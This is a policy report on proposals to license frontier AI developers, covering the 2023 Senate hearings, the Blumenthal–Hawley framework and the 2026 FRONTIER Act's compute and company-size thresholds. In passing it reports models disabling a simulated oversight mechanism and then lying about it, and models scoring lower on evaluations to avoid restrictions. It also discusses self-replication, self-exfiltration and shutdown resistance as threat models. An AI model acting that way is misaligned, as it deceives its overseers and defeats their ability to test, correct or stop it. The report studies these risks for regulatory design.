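# Licensing frontier AI developers as a check on both misuse and loss of control

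## What a license is and which AI risks it could cover

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be illegal. In the US, people and companies already need one to run a nuclear reactor, sell a vaccine or practice law. Proposals to license frontier AI developers would extend this requirement to companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Depending on the proposal, a company would need a license to train a model, use it in-house, or release it to others.

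No federal statute requires frontier AI developers to hold a license today. In 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued for licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework. Policy then moved away from licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the heaviest state bills failed, while the milder ones that became law mostly require developers to write and publish a safety plan. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

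### How a license changes the default

Most commercial activity is lawful until a legislature prohibits it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a federal AI licensing scheme, says that under this default any firm in the United States may train a model of any size, at any time and at whatever risk it is willing to accept. State laws have since added duties to publish and report but leave the default in place. A licensing requirement reverses the default by making the activity unlawful unless the company shows that it meets the license's conditions.

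Drug law shows how reversing the burden of proof works in practice. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to deny an application, which amendments in 1962 extended to 180 days. If a product becomes legal when the deadline passes, the burden shifts back to the regulator, who again has to find the problem.

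*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same logic to AI: if regulators cannot be confident that the risks of a training run are low enough, the run should not go ahead. An ordinary prohibition gives companies the benefit of the doubt, while a license puts the burden of proof on the applicant. This suits the AI industry because developers know far more about their products than officials do, and a license gives them a reason to share that evidence.

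Legislative proposals often combine licensing with other instruments, and the terms are easy to confuse. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) gives working definitions of disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. The table adds liability and sorts all five by whether a developer needs the government's consent to proceed.

| Instrument | What the developer owes | May it proceed without consent? |
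|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information to the public | Yes |
| Registration | Information to a government agency | Yes, once it has filed |
| Mandatory testing or audit | Cooperation with a tester, and the results | Yes, unless some other rule attaches consequences to the results |
| Liability | Compensation or a penalty after harm | Yes, at its own financial risk |
| License | Evidence that satisfies the authority | No |

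Registration comes closest to licensing because it also forbids an activity until someone has filed the required paperwork. For example, people who agree to act for foreign governments in the United States must register with the Department of Justice before doing the work. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe registration as something like checking a box, whereas a licensing authority reviews and deliberates before it grants anything. They also warn that the label a law uses can be misleading. Federal pesticide "registration" depends on a detailed weighing of costs and benefits, which makes it a license in substance.

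A scheme can also work like a license without being called one. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to order a product's recall effectively controls whether it goes on sale, since a company gains little by releasing something the regulator will recall the next day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches how other duties could grow into a license. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe (a "safety case"), and eventually wait for approval, which is the only one of these steps that is a license.

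A licensing rule would require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. Testing is easy to confuse with licensing because both let government or outside experts examine a model before the public sees it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a poor result does not by itself make a release unlawful. CSIS reports that Illinois has gone further by making third-party evaluation compulsory, though this is still weaker than requiring approval.

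*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential case for licensing by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, contrasts liability and fines, which apply after a breach, with licensing, which prevents one. It proposes reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. The case for prevention is strongest where no later remedy exists. For example, a court that can order a company to pay for damage still cannot retrieve a model whose files thousands of people have already copied.

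### Licensing a company and approving a model

A law can license an organization or one of its products, and *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that either would be possible for AI. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration does both: it certifies each new type of airplane and separately certifies the facilities that manufacture airplanes.

A license for an AI company would depend on practices that outlast any single model, such as how well the developer guards against theft, whether it assesses risk before training, and whether it records its accidents. Approval of a model would depend on what that particular model can do and how it behaves. Developers often update their models to fix faults or keep up with new conditions, and Guha and colleagues point out that an update can alter a model's behavior and its vulnerability to misuse or attack. A company license would remain valid after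 an update, but model approval would require a rule for deciding when an updated model counts as a new one, and a strict rule would delay repairs as well as other changes.

A company license can cover models that no one outside the company has seen, which product approval at the point of sale cannot. But developers cannot fully predict what behavior training will produce, so good procedures do not guarantee a good model. A regulator that has reviewed only the company's procedures knows little about whether the company can control its next model.

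### Where permission could fall in a model's life

In this report, a checkpoint is the stage at which a developer needs permission. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a partly trained model.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides development into stages that run from collecting data to updating a finished product. Five moments matter for licensing.

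The earliest stage at which a regulator could require a license is planning, when the developer chooses a design, training data and an amount of computing power. Many proposals use the amount of computing power to decide who must apply. At this stage the regulator can read forecasts and inspect security arrangements, but it has no new model to examine.

Training follows in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company loses less if a regulator refuses permission before training rather than after. However, Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come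 increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, both of which come after pre-training. A regulator deciding before pre-training therefore knows less about what the system will be able to do than it once would have.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model ever reaches customers. Outsiders see little of it, and *Frontier AI Regulation* observes that it blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it, because staff and paid testers use models well before release, and a company might keep one permanently in-house to produce inventions that it then sells. Licensing designs can easily miss this stage. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for example, concentrates on training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and access through a programming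 interface, rather than on internal use. *Certified Safe* does list covert internal deployment among the ways a company might evade its license.

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model after release if it keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Publishing the weights removes that control, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily. For a model whose weights will be published, release is therefore the last point at which a regulator's refusal has much effect.

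A checkpoint after release would cover monitoring and updates. It would require the developer to get new permission for a significant change, or let the authority revisit its decision when the model behaves in ways nobody foresaw.

### Misuse, loss of control and controllability

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Licensing proposals mostly aim to prevent harms in the first two categories. Systemic risks, such as disruption of the labor market, come from wide adoption, so licensing a single developer or model is poorly suited to preventing them.

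A person misuses an AI model when he deliberately uses it to cause harm. For example, a novice might ask a model to talk him through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give such a person meaningful help.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot reliably detect, correct or stop. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction and use the term more narrowly, for scenarios in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The wider sense is more useful for licensing because a regulator would want to act on oversight failures well before they become irreversible. They describe a small laboratory example in which researchers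 told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe scenarios are. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they assessed lacked the necessary abilities, but reported that the relevant abilities were improving. Their evidence ends in December 2025.

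Controllability is the degree to which a developer can direct, monitor, correct and stop a model, including when the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. If an agent starts rewriting files unrelated to its task, controllability covers whether staff notice, whether they can halt the agent, and whether their correction still holds a week later. It depends on the setting as well as the model. A model used as a customer-service chatbot has few ways to cause trouble, but the same model with access to cloud computing accounts could set up new computing resources for itself or copy its weights elsewhere.

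Making an AI agent highly controllable does not prevent misuse by whoever controls it, because an agent that follows every instruction exactly will also follow a criminal's. Similarly, a model's refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen does not show that its developer could shut it down.

### Whether the source of harm matters

A rule is risk-neutral here if its legal force does not depend on whether harm would come from a person misusing the model or from the model itself. Licensing seems to qualify, because a refusal to grant a license binds the company whatever the reason for it. A model that nobody trains cannot help a bioterrorist or escape its developer's control.

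Misuse and loss of control can also depend on the same capabilities. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, attention centered on the model's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. A criminal could use that ability to break into a hospital's computer systems. Bengio and colleagues list offensive cyber capabilities among those that could help an AI system resist attempts to shut it down. They also describe a mixed case, in which a person deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control, so that misuse causes loss of control.

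A licensing body can refuse a license only on grounds set out in its statute. All the American state bills that CSIS compared cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most, but not all, also cover loss of control. If a licensing statute covered only models that help people build weapons, officials would have no basis for refusing a license for a model that resisted correction but did not help people build weapons.

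The timing of a license check can also affect which risks it covers. Apart from insiders and thieves, people can misuse a model only after its release, so a check at release addresses much of the misuse risk. But a model that evades oversight while working on its developer's own systems could do damage months earlier, before the developer has applied for a license.

Misuse and loss of control differ most in how they are tested. Evaluators can measure the danger of misuse by seeing how far a person gets with the model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being evaluated, and that in some experiments models scored lower after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. This weakens tests for misuse too, but it is a more serious problem for tests of control, because the behavior being tested can itself distort the result. Testing for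 control is even harder before training, because there is no finished model to test. A body created to stop people misusing AI could make training conditional on evidence that the developer will be able to control the model, but only if its statute allowed that condition and someone could produce the evidence in time.

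## The licensing proposals made in the Senate in 2023

Between May and September 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held three hearings on how Congress should regulate AI. Its chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. Witnesses from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA testified, as did four academics. Four days before the third hearing, the two senators announced a one-page framework whose first proposal was a federal licensing regime. AI escaping human control came up at all three hearings, but the senators left it out of their framework.

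### What Sam Altman asked for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on May 16. In his opening statement, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some level of capability. But in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he proposed "licensing or registration requirements", which left Congress the weaker option of registration.

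Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out to Altman that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a license and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take the license away, which Graham thought would give companies a strong reason to behave.

Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records a three-part plan. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the license. Safety standards would specify tests a model must pass before deployment. Independent experts, in addition to the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

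Altman's example of a test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. OpenAI had already tried something like this before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, when an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, did a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to take certain actions autonomously. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, deliberately or not. Although his question was about dangerous people, Altman answered it with a test of what a model might do by itself, so loss of control was part of OpenAI's licensing proposal from the start.

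The test covers only part of the problem, though. If a model cannot copy itself to another server even when testers ask it to, that is good evidence that it will not escape that way. But nobody yet knows whether a model that can copy itself would ever try, or whether staff would notice and stop it, and controllability depends on both. A test before deployment also comes too late for a model that escapes during in-house use.

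Altman was less clear about whether a license should come before training. Hawley asked him about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman rejected the pause and emphasized audits, adversarial testing and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". He did not explain what a company would show before it had a model to test. He added that OpenAI saw no reason at the time to hold back from training its next model, but might later find one. No other witness in May came as close to proposing that training itself depend on evidence of safety.

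Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define which models the law would cover. Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure but that he preferred to use capabilities. Speaking off the cuff, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents. He did not mention self-replication, so a law that copied only those two examples would not have required a license for a model that could copy itself but had neither ability, and nobody would have had to run the escape test he had proposed on it.

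He also did not want the license to apply yet. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he was thinking of AI that approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most kinds of work, not the models of 2023. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that start-ups and open-source developers should have room to work.

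### Review before wide release, and IBM's case against a new agency

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted to require permission only for products that would reach a large number of people. He asked for "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before a company introduced something to 100 million people. The developer would have to submit a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would judge whether it was good enough. A monitoring agency could later recall the product. Marcus had signed the open letter, but he told Hawley that he cared about a moratorium on deployment. Research could continue, and a company could first release a product to a million or ten million people and find the problems while they were still small.

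A staged release works well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, which was one of Marcus's main worries. It does less against loss of control, since one copy of a model in one laboratory could cause it. Marcus came closer to that risk when he talked about Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. By his account, however, people outside OpenAI built Auto-GPT a few weeks after OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, so a reviewer of ChatGPT would have had to predict what strangers would make from it.

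Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued against a new agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. She said that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present harms. But when Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce these tools, she replied "some of them, potentially, yes". She also agreed with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

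Hirono objected that regulating AI by use is hard because the same model can write a joke for one person and help another commit election fraud. The objection is stronger for loss of control, because a rule about uses takes effect only when somebody applies a model to, say, hiring or lending. A model that disables the monitoring on its developer's own network causes a serious problem before anyone puts it to a regulated use.

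The senators had doubts about an agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and he preferred to let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, but he shared Hawley's worry about capture and warned that heavy rules could keep out small companies while changing nothing else. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that without money and scientific expertise for a new agency, "you guys will run circles around them".

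### Control of AI takes over the July hearing

By July 25 the discussion had shifted toward loss of control. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) hearings, Blumenthal opens with a fear he had heard from the public, that of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating". He wanted an agency that would also fund research on countermeasures, for example against an AI system that resists every attempt to turn it off. He saw consensus forming on several ideas, including licensing for companies that do high-risk AI development.

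Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, called for licensing people and organizations. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits, and the rules would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. His proposal is closer to licensing a company than to approving a model. Bengio was concerned about both malicious users and systems that develop strategies their makers never wanted. He told the senators to consider who has access to a system, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect in the world. A regulator judging whether a system can be controlled would need to know all of these except perhaps who has access.

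He also estimated that good regulation could cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by "maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but did not explain at the hearing how he reached it, so the number is best treated as an expert's guess that regulation would help a great deal. He also wanted governments to fund defenses because, he said, some people would ignore any rule.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves, supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency. He put more emphasis on two other rules. One required a kill switch that someone must activate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. The other was compulsory recall, under which a company whose system broke the rules would have to withdraw it until the company could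 demonstrate that the system would never break them again. Russell's examples of violations ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. With the kill switch, his rules covered harm from the model as well as from its users.

He favored recall because the threat of losing a product would push companies to spend their own money on understanding how their models work, and no agency could match their funding. He estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times what the National Science Foundation had for all of its fields. But a recall comes after release and does little against a model that has already copied itself elsewhere, and the kill switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time.

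Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. Though he did not ask for a license by name, a law that forbids release until a model passes is a license in substance. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened fast.

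Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted Congress to act quickly because of the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying that risk with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could already fill in some of the steps that textbooks and Google leave out, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He expected models that could copy themselves autonomously to come later, but gave no date. He suggested building the testing system around one danger first and adding others later, so a body that began by screening for misuse could go on to screen for loss of control without Congress having to start again.

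Amodei acknowledged that testing was in its infancy and that it was hard to detect everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely, even though the tests are supposed to make release safe. If nobody could measure the risks, he said, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". This problem applies to every proposal the subcommittee heard, because an agency that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one has no good basis for granting or refusing a license.

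Late in the hearing Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether the law should require developers to be able to terminate their systems, as part of testing and auditing. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested their models for self-replication, that Russell wanted developers to have such an obligation, and that Microsoft called the idea "safety brakes". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the requirement made a lot of sense, because testers would sometimes clear a model that later turned out to be dangerous. The exchange took place six weeks before the framework came out.

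### Microsoft's support and Woodrow Hartzog's criticism

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8 and held a hearing on it four days later. The framework proposed a licensing regime, more legal liability for AI companies, export controls, disclosure duties and protections for consumers and children.

In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Microsoft president Brad Smith called it "a strong and positive step". Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so two closely connected companies had now supported licensing. According to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, Smith also argued for licensing cloud infrastructure providers, the companies whose data centers run AI models for others. A regulator could then also intervene through the cloud provider if a developer ignored its own license.

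Smith compared safety brakes to the circuit breakers in a building, according to *Oversight of AI* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the hearing. He proposed requiring them for AI that controls or manages critical infrastructure. This rule would cover a power company's grid software, but not an AI agent writing code inside a developer's own laboratory, unless Congress counted the laboratory as critical infrastructure.

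Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought Congress was about to settle for "half-measures" such as audits, assessments, certifications and controls added after deployment. He said these were useful but gave lawmakers "the illusion that we've done enough". He wanted Congress to limit abuses of power directly and to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

Licensing could in principle address Hartzog's question, because an authority that can refuse a license can stop a system from being built. This works only if the law lets the authority refuse because of what the system is or does. If applicants only have to show that they run audits and assessments, licensing combines the half-measures he criticized.

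William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, took the opposite view to the July witnesses about the danger. He agreed that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are difficult to detect, and that nobody should release them until they are safe. But he told the senators that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction". Crowell & Moring's account includes no argument for this claim, and Dally's own point about hidden capabilities is a reason to be less confident in it.

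### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework clause by clause

Senator Blumenthal's office published a one-page text with five headings. The first section proposes licensing by an "independent oversight body".

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It sets no threshold for computing power or capability. By naming GPT-4, the senators went further than Altman, who had told Hirono that he did not want licensing for existing models. They also borrowed IBM's idea of regulating AI by its use, and the facial recognition example extends the framework to much smaller companies and systems far from the frontier.

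The clause does not make clear whether companies must hold a license. Its heading refers to a licensing regime, but the sentence about who is covered only requires companies to "register" with the oversight body. Crowell & Moring read this as a duty to register and to pursue a license. The text does not explicitly require a company without a license to stop training or selling its models.

Companies would have to give the body information about their models, and they would need to maintain four programs to be licensed. The table shows how each program could produce evidence that a developer can control its model, and how a company could run the program without producing such evidence.

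| Program in the framework | Evidence of control it could produce | How a company could comply without such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A study of whether staff could halt an agent that ignores instructions | Study only privacy, bias and misuse |
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests for self-replication or resistance to shutdown | Test only accuracy and the refusal of harmful requests |
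| Data governance | Records showing which training data might encourage deception | Keep records only of consent and copyright |
| Adverse incident reporting | Reports of a model acting outside its instructions | Report only injuries to customers |

The four conditions are procedural. A company must maintain a testing program, but the framework sets no result that a model has to achieve. A developer that found its model copying itself onto other machines, and carefully documented the finding, would still have a testing program. The clause would, however, allow the oversight body to decide that adequate risk management includes proof that staff can shut a model down. Whether developers had to provide such evidence of controllability would depend on the final statute and on the people running the body.

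The framework is also vague about timing. It requires testing before "deployment" but does not define the term, so a developer could argue that using a model in-house does not count. None of its conditions mentions training, whereas Altman had asked in his written testimony for requirements on "development and release".

The oversight body could audit companies "seeking licenses". The framework does not mention audits of existing license holders or a power to revoke licenses, although Graham and Altman had agreed on that power in May. The body would work with other enforcers, and the senators suggested letting state attorneys general, an office both had held, enforce the law alongside it. The body would also monitor technological developments and report on the economic effects of AI, such as lost jobs. Monitoring and reporting would let it study loss of control but not stop a training run.

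The one-sentence conflict-of-interest clause calls for strong rules for the body's personnel, to reduce regulatory capture and the "revolving door" through which officials move between an agency and the industry it regulates. It does not specify any rule, such as a waiting period before an official may join an AI company. The proposal also includes Hawley's preferred remedy, which would let people sue AI companies directly. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI.

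The harms named in the framework include breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights, sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, election interference and the transfer of advanced AI to China and Russia. The framework does not mention loss of control. It also omits biological weapons, even though Amodei had made them the center of his testimony, so the omissions were not limited to risks that some people considered science fiction. Two provisions, read broadly, might cover a runaway model, but only after it had caused harm. Companies would be liable when their systems "otherwise cause cognizable harms", and a public database would record AI failures that cause harm.

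The senators kept the phrase "safety brakes" but changed its meaning. In July, Blumenthal had used it to mean the ability to terminate a system that was spreading out of control. In the framework, it appears under consumer protection and applies to companies deploying AI in high-risk situations. The examples are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. These measures would help someone whom a bank's software had refused a loan, but they would not help a developer stop an agent. The word "including" before the examples leaves room for a shutdown requirement, but a company would have no reason to interpret it that way.

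Blumenthal told the September hearing that neither he nor Hawley had "pride of ownership" in their one-page text, and they wanted detailed comments. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, responded that to license AI developers properly, the government would need to define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm that companies must deal with before release. It suggested starting with the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms that AI systems have caused. CSET was right to ask for definitions, because a licensing body cannot decide which applications to refuse without knowing which harms count. But in 2023 a list of past incidents would have contained little about loss of control, which the witnesses who feared it most expected in the future.

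Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. He and Hawley did not introduce their bill on evaluating advanced AI until 2025.

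## Who must apply, and at what stage

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not specify which models would need a license or what counted as deployment. A statute has to settle both points so that a company knows whether the law covers it and what it may do while it waits for permission. The bills that members of Congress wrote in 2026 are much more precise. Their coverage depends on characteristics of the model, the company, or both.

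### Triggers that depend on the model

The usual trigger is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training above which a legal duty applies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets it at 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would not make any developer apply for a license, but a licensing law could use its detailed rules about which developers owe which duties to decide who must apply.

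Engineers estimate the training compute of a standard language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold of 10^26. With half as much data, it would need 6 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an official can check the result against the developer's hardware. For example, 30,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations. A model's behavior can't be tested this early, which is the main reason to use compute in a law that requires permission before training.

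The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for the first training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) and other substantial modifications. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. Without this rule, the threshold would miss much of the recent progress, because a growing share of it comes from this later training.

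The count still leaves out some ways of making a model more capable. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the definition does not mention adding the large model's training to the small model's total. It also leaves out the computing power a finished model uses to run. A developer could let a model work longer on each task, or run a thousand copies of it together, without getting any closer to the threshold.

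The wording also leaves doubt about when the duties begin. A "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, even if the training isn't finished. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a run that has just begun has used almost none. The definition makes the most sense if the planned total counts. A law that required permission before training would have to make that explicit, and it would need a rule for a developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and later decides to extend it past the threshold.

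Downloaded models raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a published model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model's total compute is above the threshold, although the start-up contributed almost none of it. The bill can be read as covering the start-up or as leaving it out. Under a licensing law, the choice between these readings could decide whether a few companies or a few thousand must apply.

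The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute threshold but not lower it. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review whether an increase is warranted, considering, among other things, advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is a fair reason to raise the threshold, because large training runs become ordinary as more companies can afford them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If a new training method halves the computing power that a dangerous capability requires, a model that once needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need only 6 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it even though it is no safer. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, but in this case that would mean lowering the threshold,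 which the bill does not allow.

A capability trigger, which Altman preferred in 2023, would make licensing depend on what a model can do. A model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself would need a license however little computing power went into it. But somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do, and by then the developer has trained it and staff have probably worked with it. The law would also have to require developers to test models that might turn out not to need a license.

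A practical compromise is to use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. The FRONTIER Act does a version of this by requiring large developers to set risk thresholds and assess whether each of their frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. An efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still have such a capability, but nobody would have to test it.

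### Triggers that depend on the company

Size thresholds mainly spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act adds up a developer's gross revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and the total is recalculated on the first day of every month. It includes affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to avoid a duty by moving research into a subsidiary. Spending covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and a company cannot reduce the total by treating the money differently in its accounts.

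The bill then sorts developers into three tiers. The table lists the duties for each tier as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
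| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-approved verifier for continuing assessment |

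In the two upper tiers, a large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while a very large developer's verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate. A large developer could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework, as long as the framework met the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set. The Foundation for American Innovation also draws this distinction between the audits in its analysis of the bill.

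Obernolte and Trahan had set these thresholds differently in their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. As FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, the draft covered a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws in California and New York used revenue only to identify large developers. The draft's threshold for large developers was $500 million in revenue, according to a news story on ArcaMax. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing could therefore have trained frontier models without being covered. The July bill removed the revenue minimum from the lowest tier and added spending to the criteria for the upper tiers.

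This fixed only part of the problem, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Suppose a laboratory raises $12 billion, spends all of it on training, and earns $40 million in three years. It spends enough for the top tier but earns too little for the middle one, so it has only the duties of the bottom tier. If it also never deploys a model outside the company, it never has to publish a transparency report. Its main remaining duty would be to report critical safety incidents after they happen.

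Such a laboratory poses little risk of misuse by the public, who cannot reach its models. But it could pose a serious risk of loss of control, because its own agents may be working on its network every day. Revenue is a poor guide to that risk because it measures a company's sales, not what its models can do. Spending is a better guide because training a frontier model is expensive. Congress could close the gap by moving a company up a tier when it meets either the revenue test or the spending test. A licensing law could avoid the gap by requiring every developer above the compute threshold to apply, and using company size only to decide how much paperwork each applicant must file.

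A licensing law also needs different timing for company triggers. The FRONTIER Act gives a company at least 90 days to publish its framework after it first becomes a large developer, which is reasonable for writing a document. But a developer with the 30,000 chips in the earlier example could almost finish a training run of 10^26 operations in that time, so a company would have to apply for its license before it became a large developer.

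By early December 2026 Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with two newer bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter *Transformer*. They report that Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version and that it does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have done so in some areas. They mention no change to the tiers, but their comparison is brief, so the figures in the table are certain only for the July bill.

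### Permission before release

A release checkpoint suits misuse by outsiders, who cannot use the model before then. Officials can also base the decision on tests of the finished model, including how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Thieves and insiders can misuse a model before its release is approved, so a licensing law that acts only at release needs a separate security rule, such as the FRONTIER Act's requirement that large developers explain how they protect unpublished weights.

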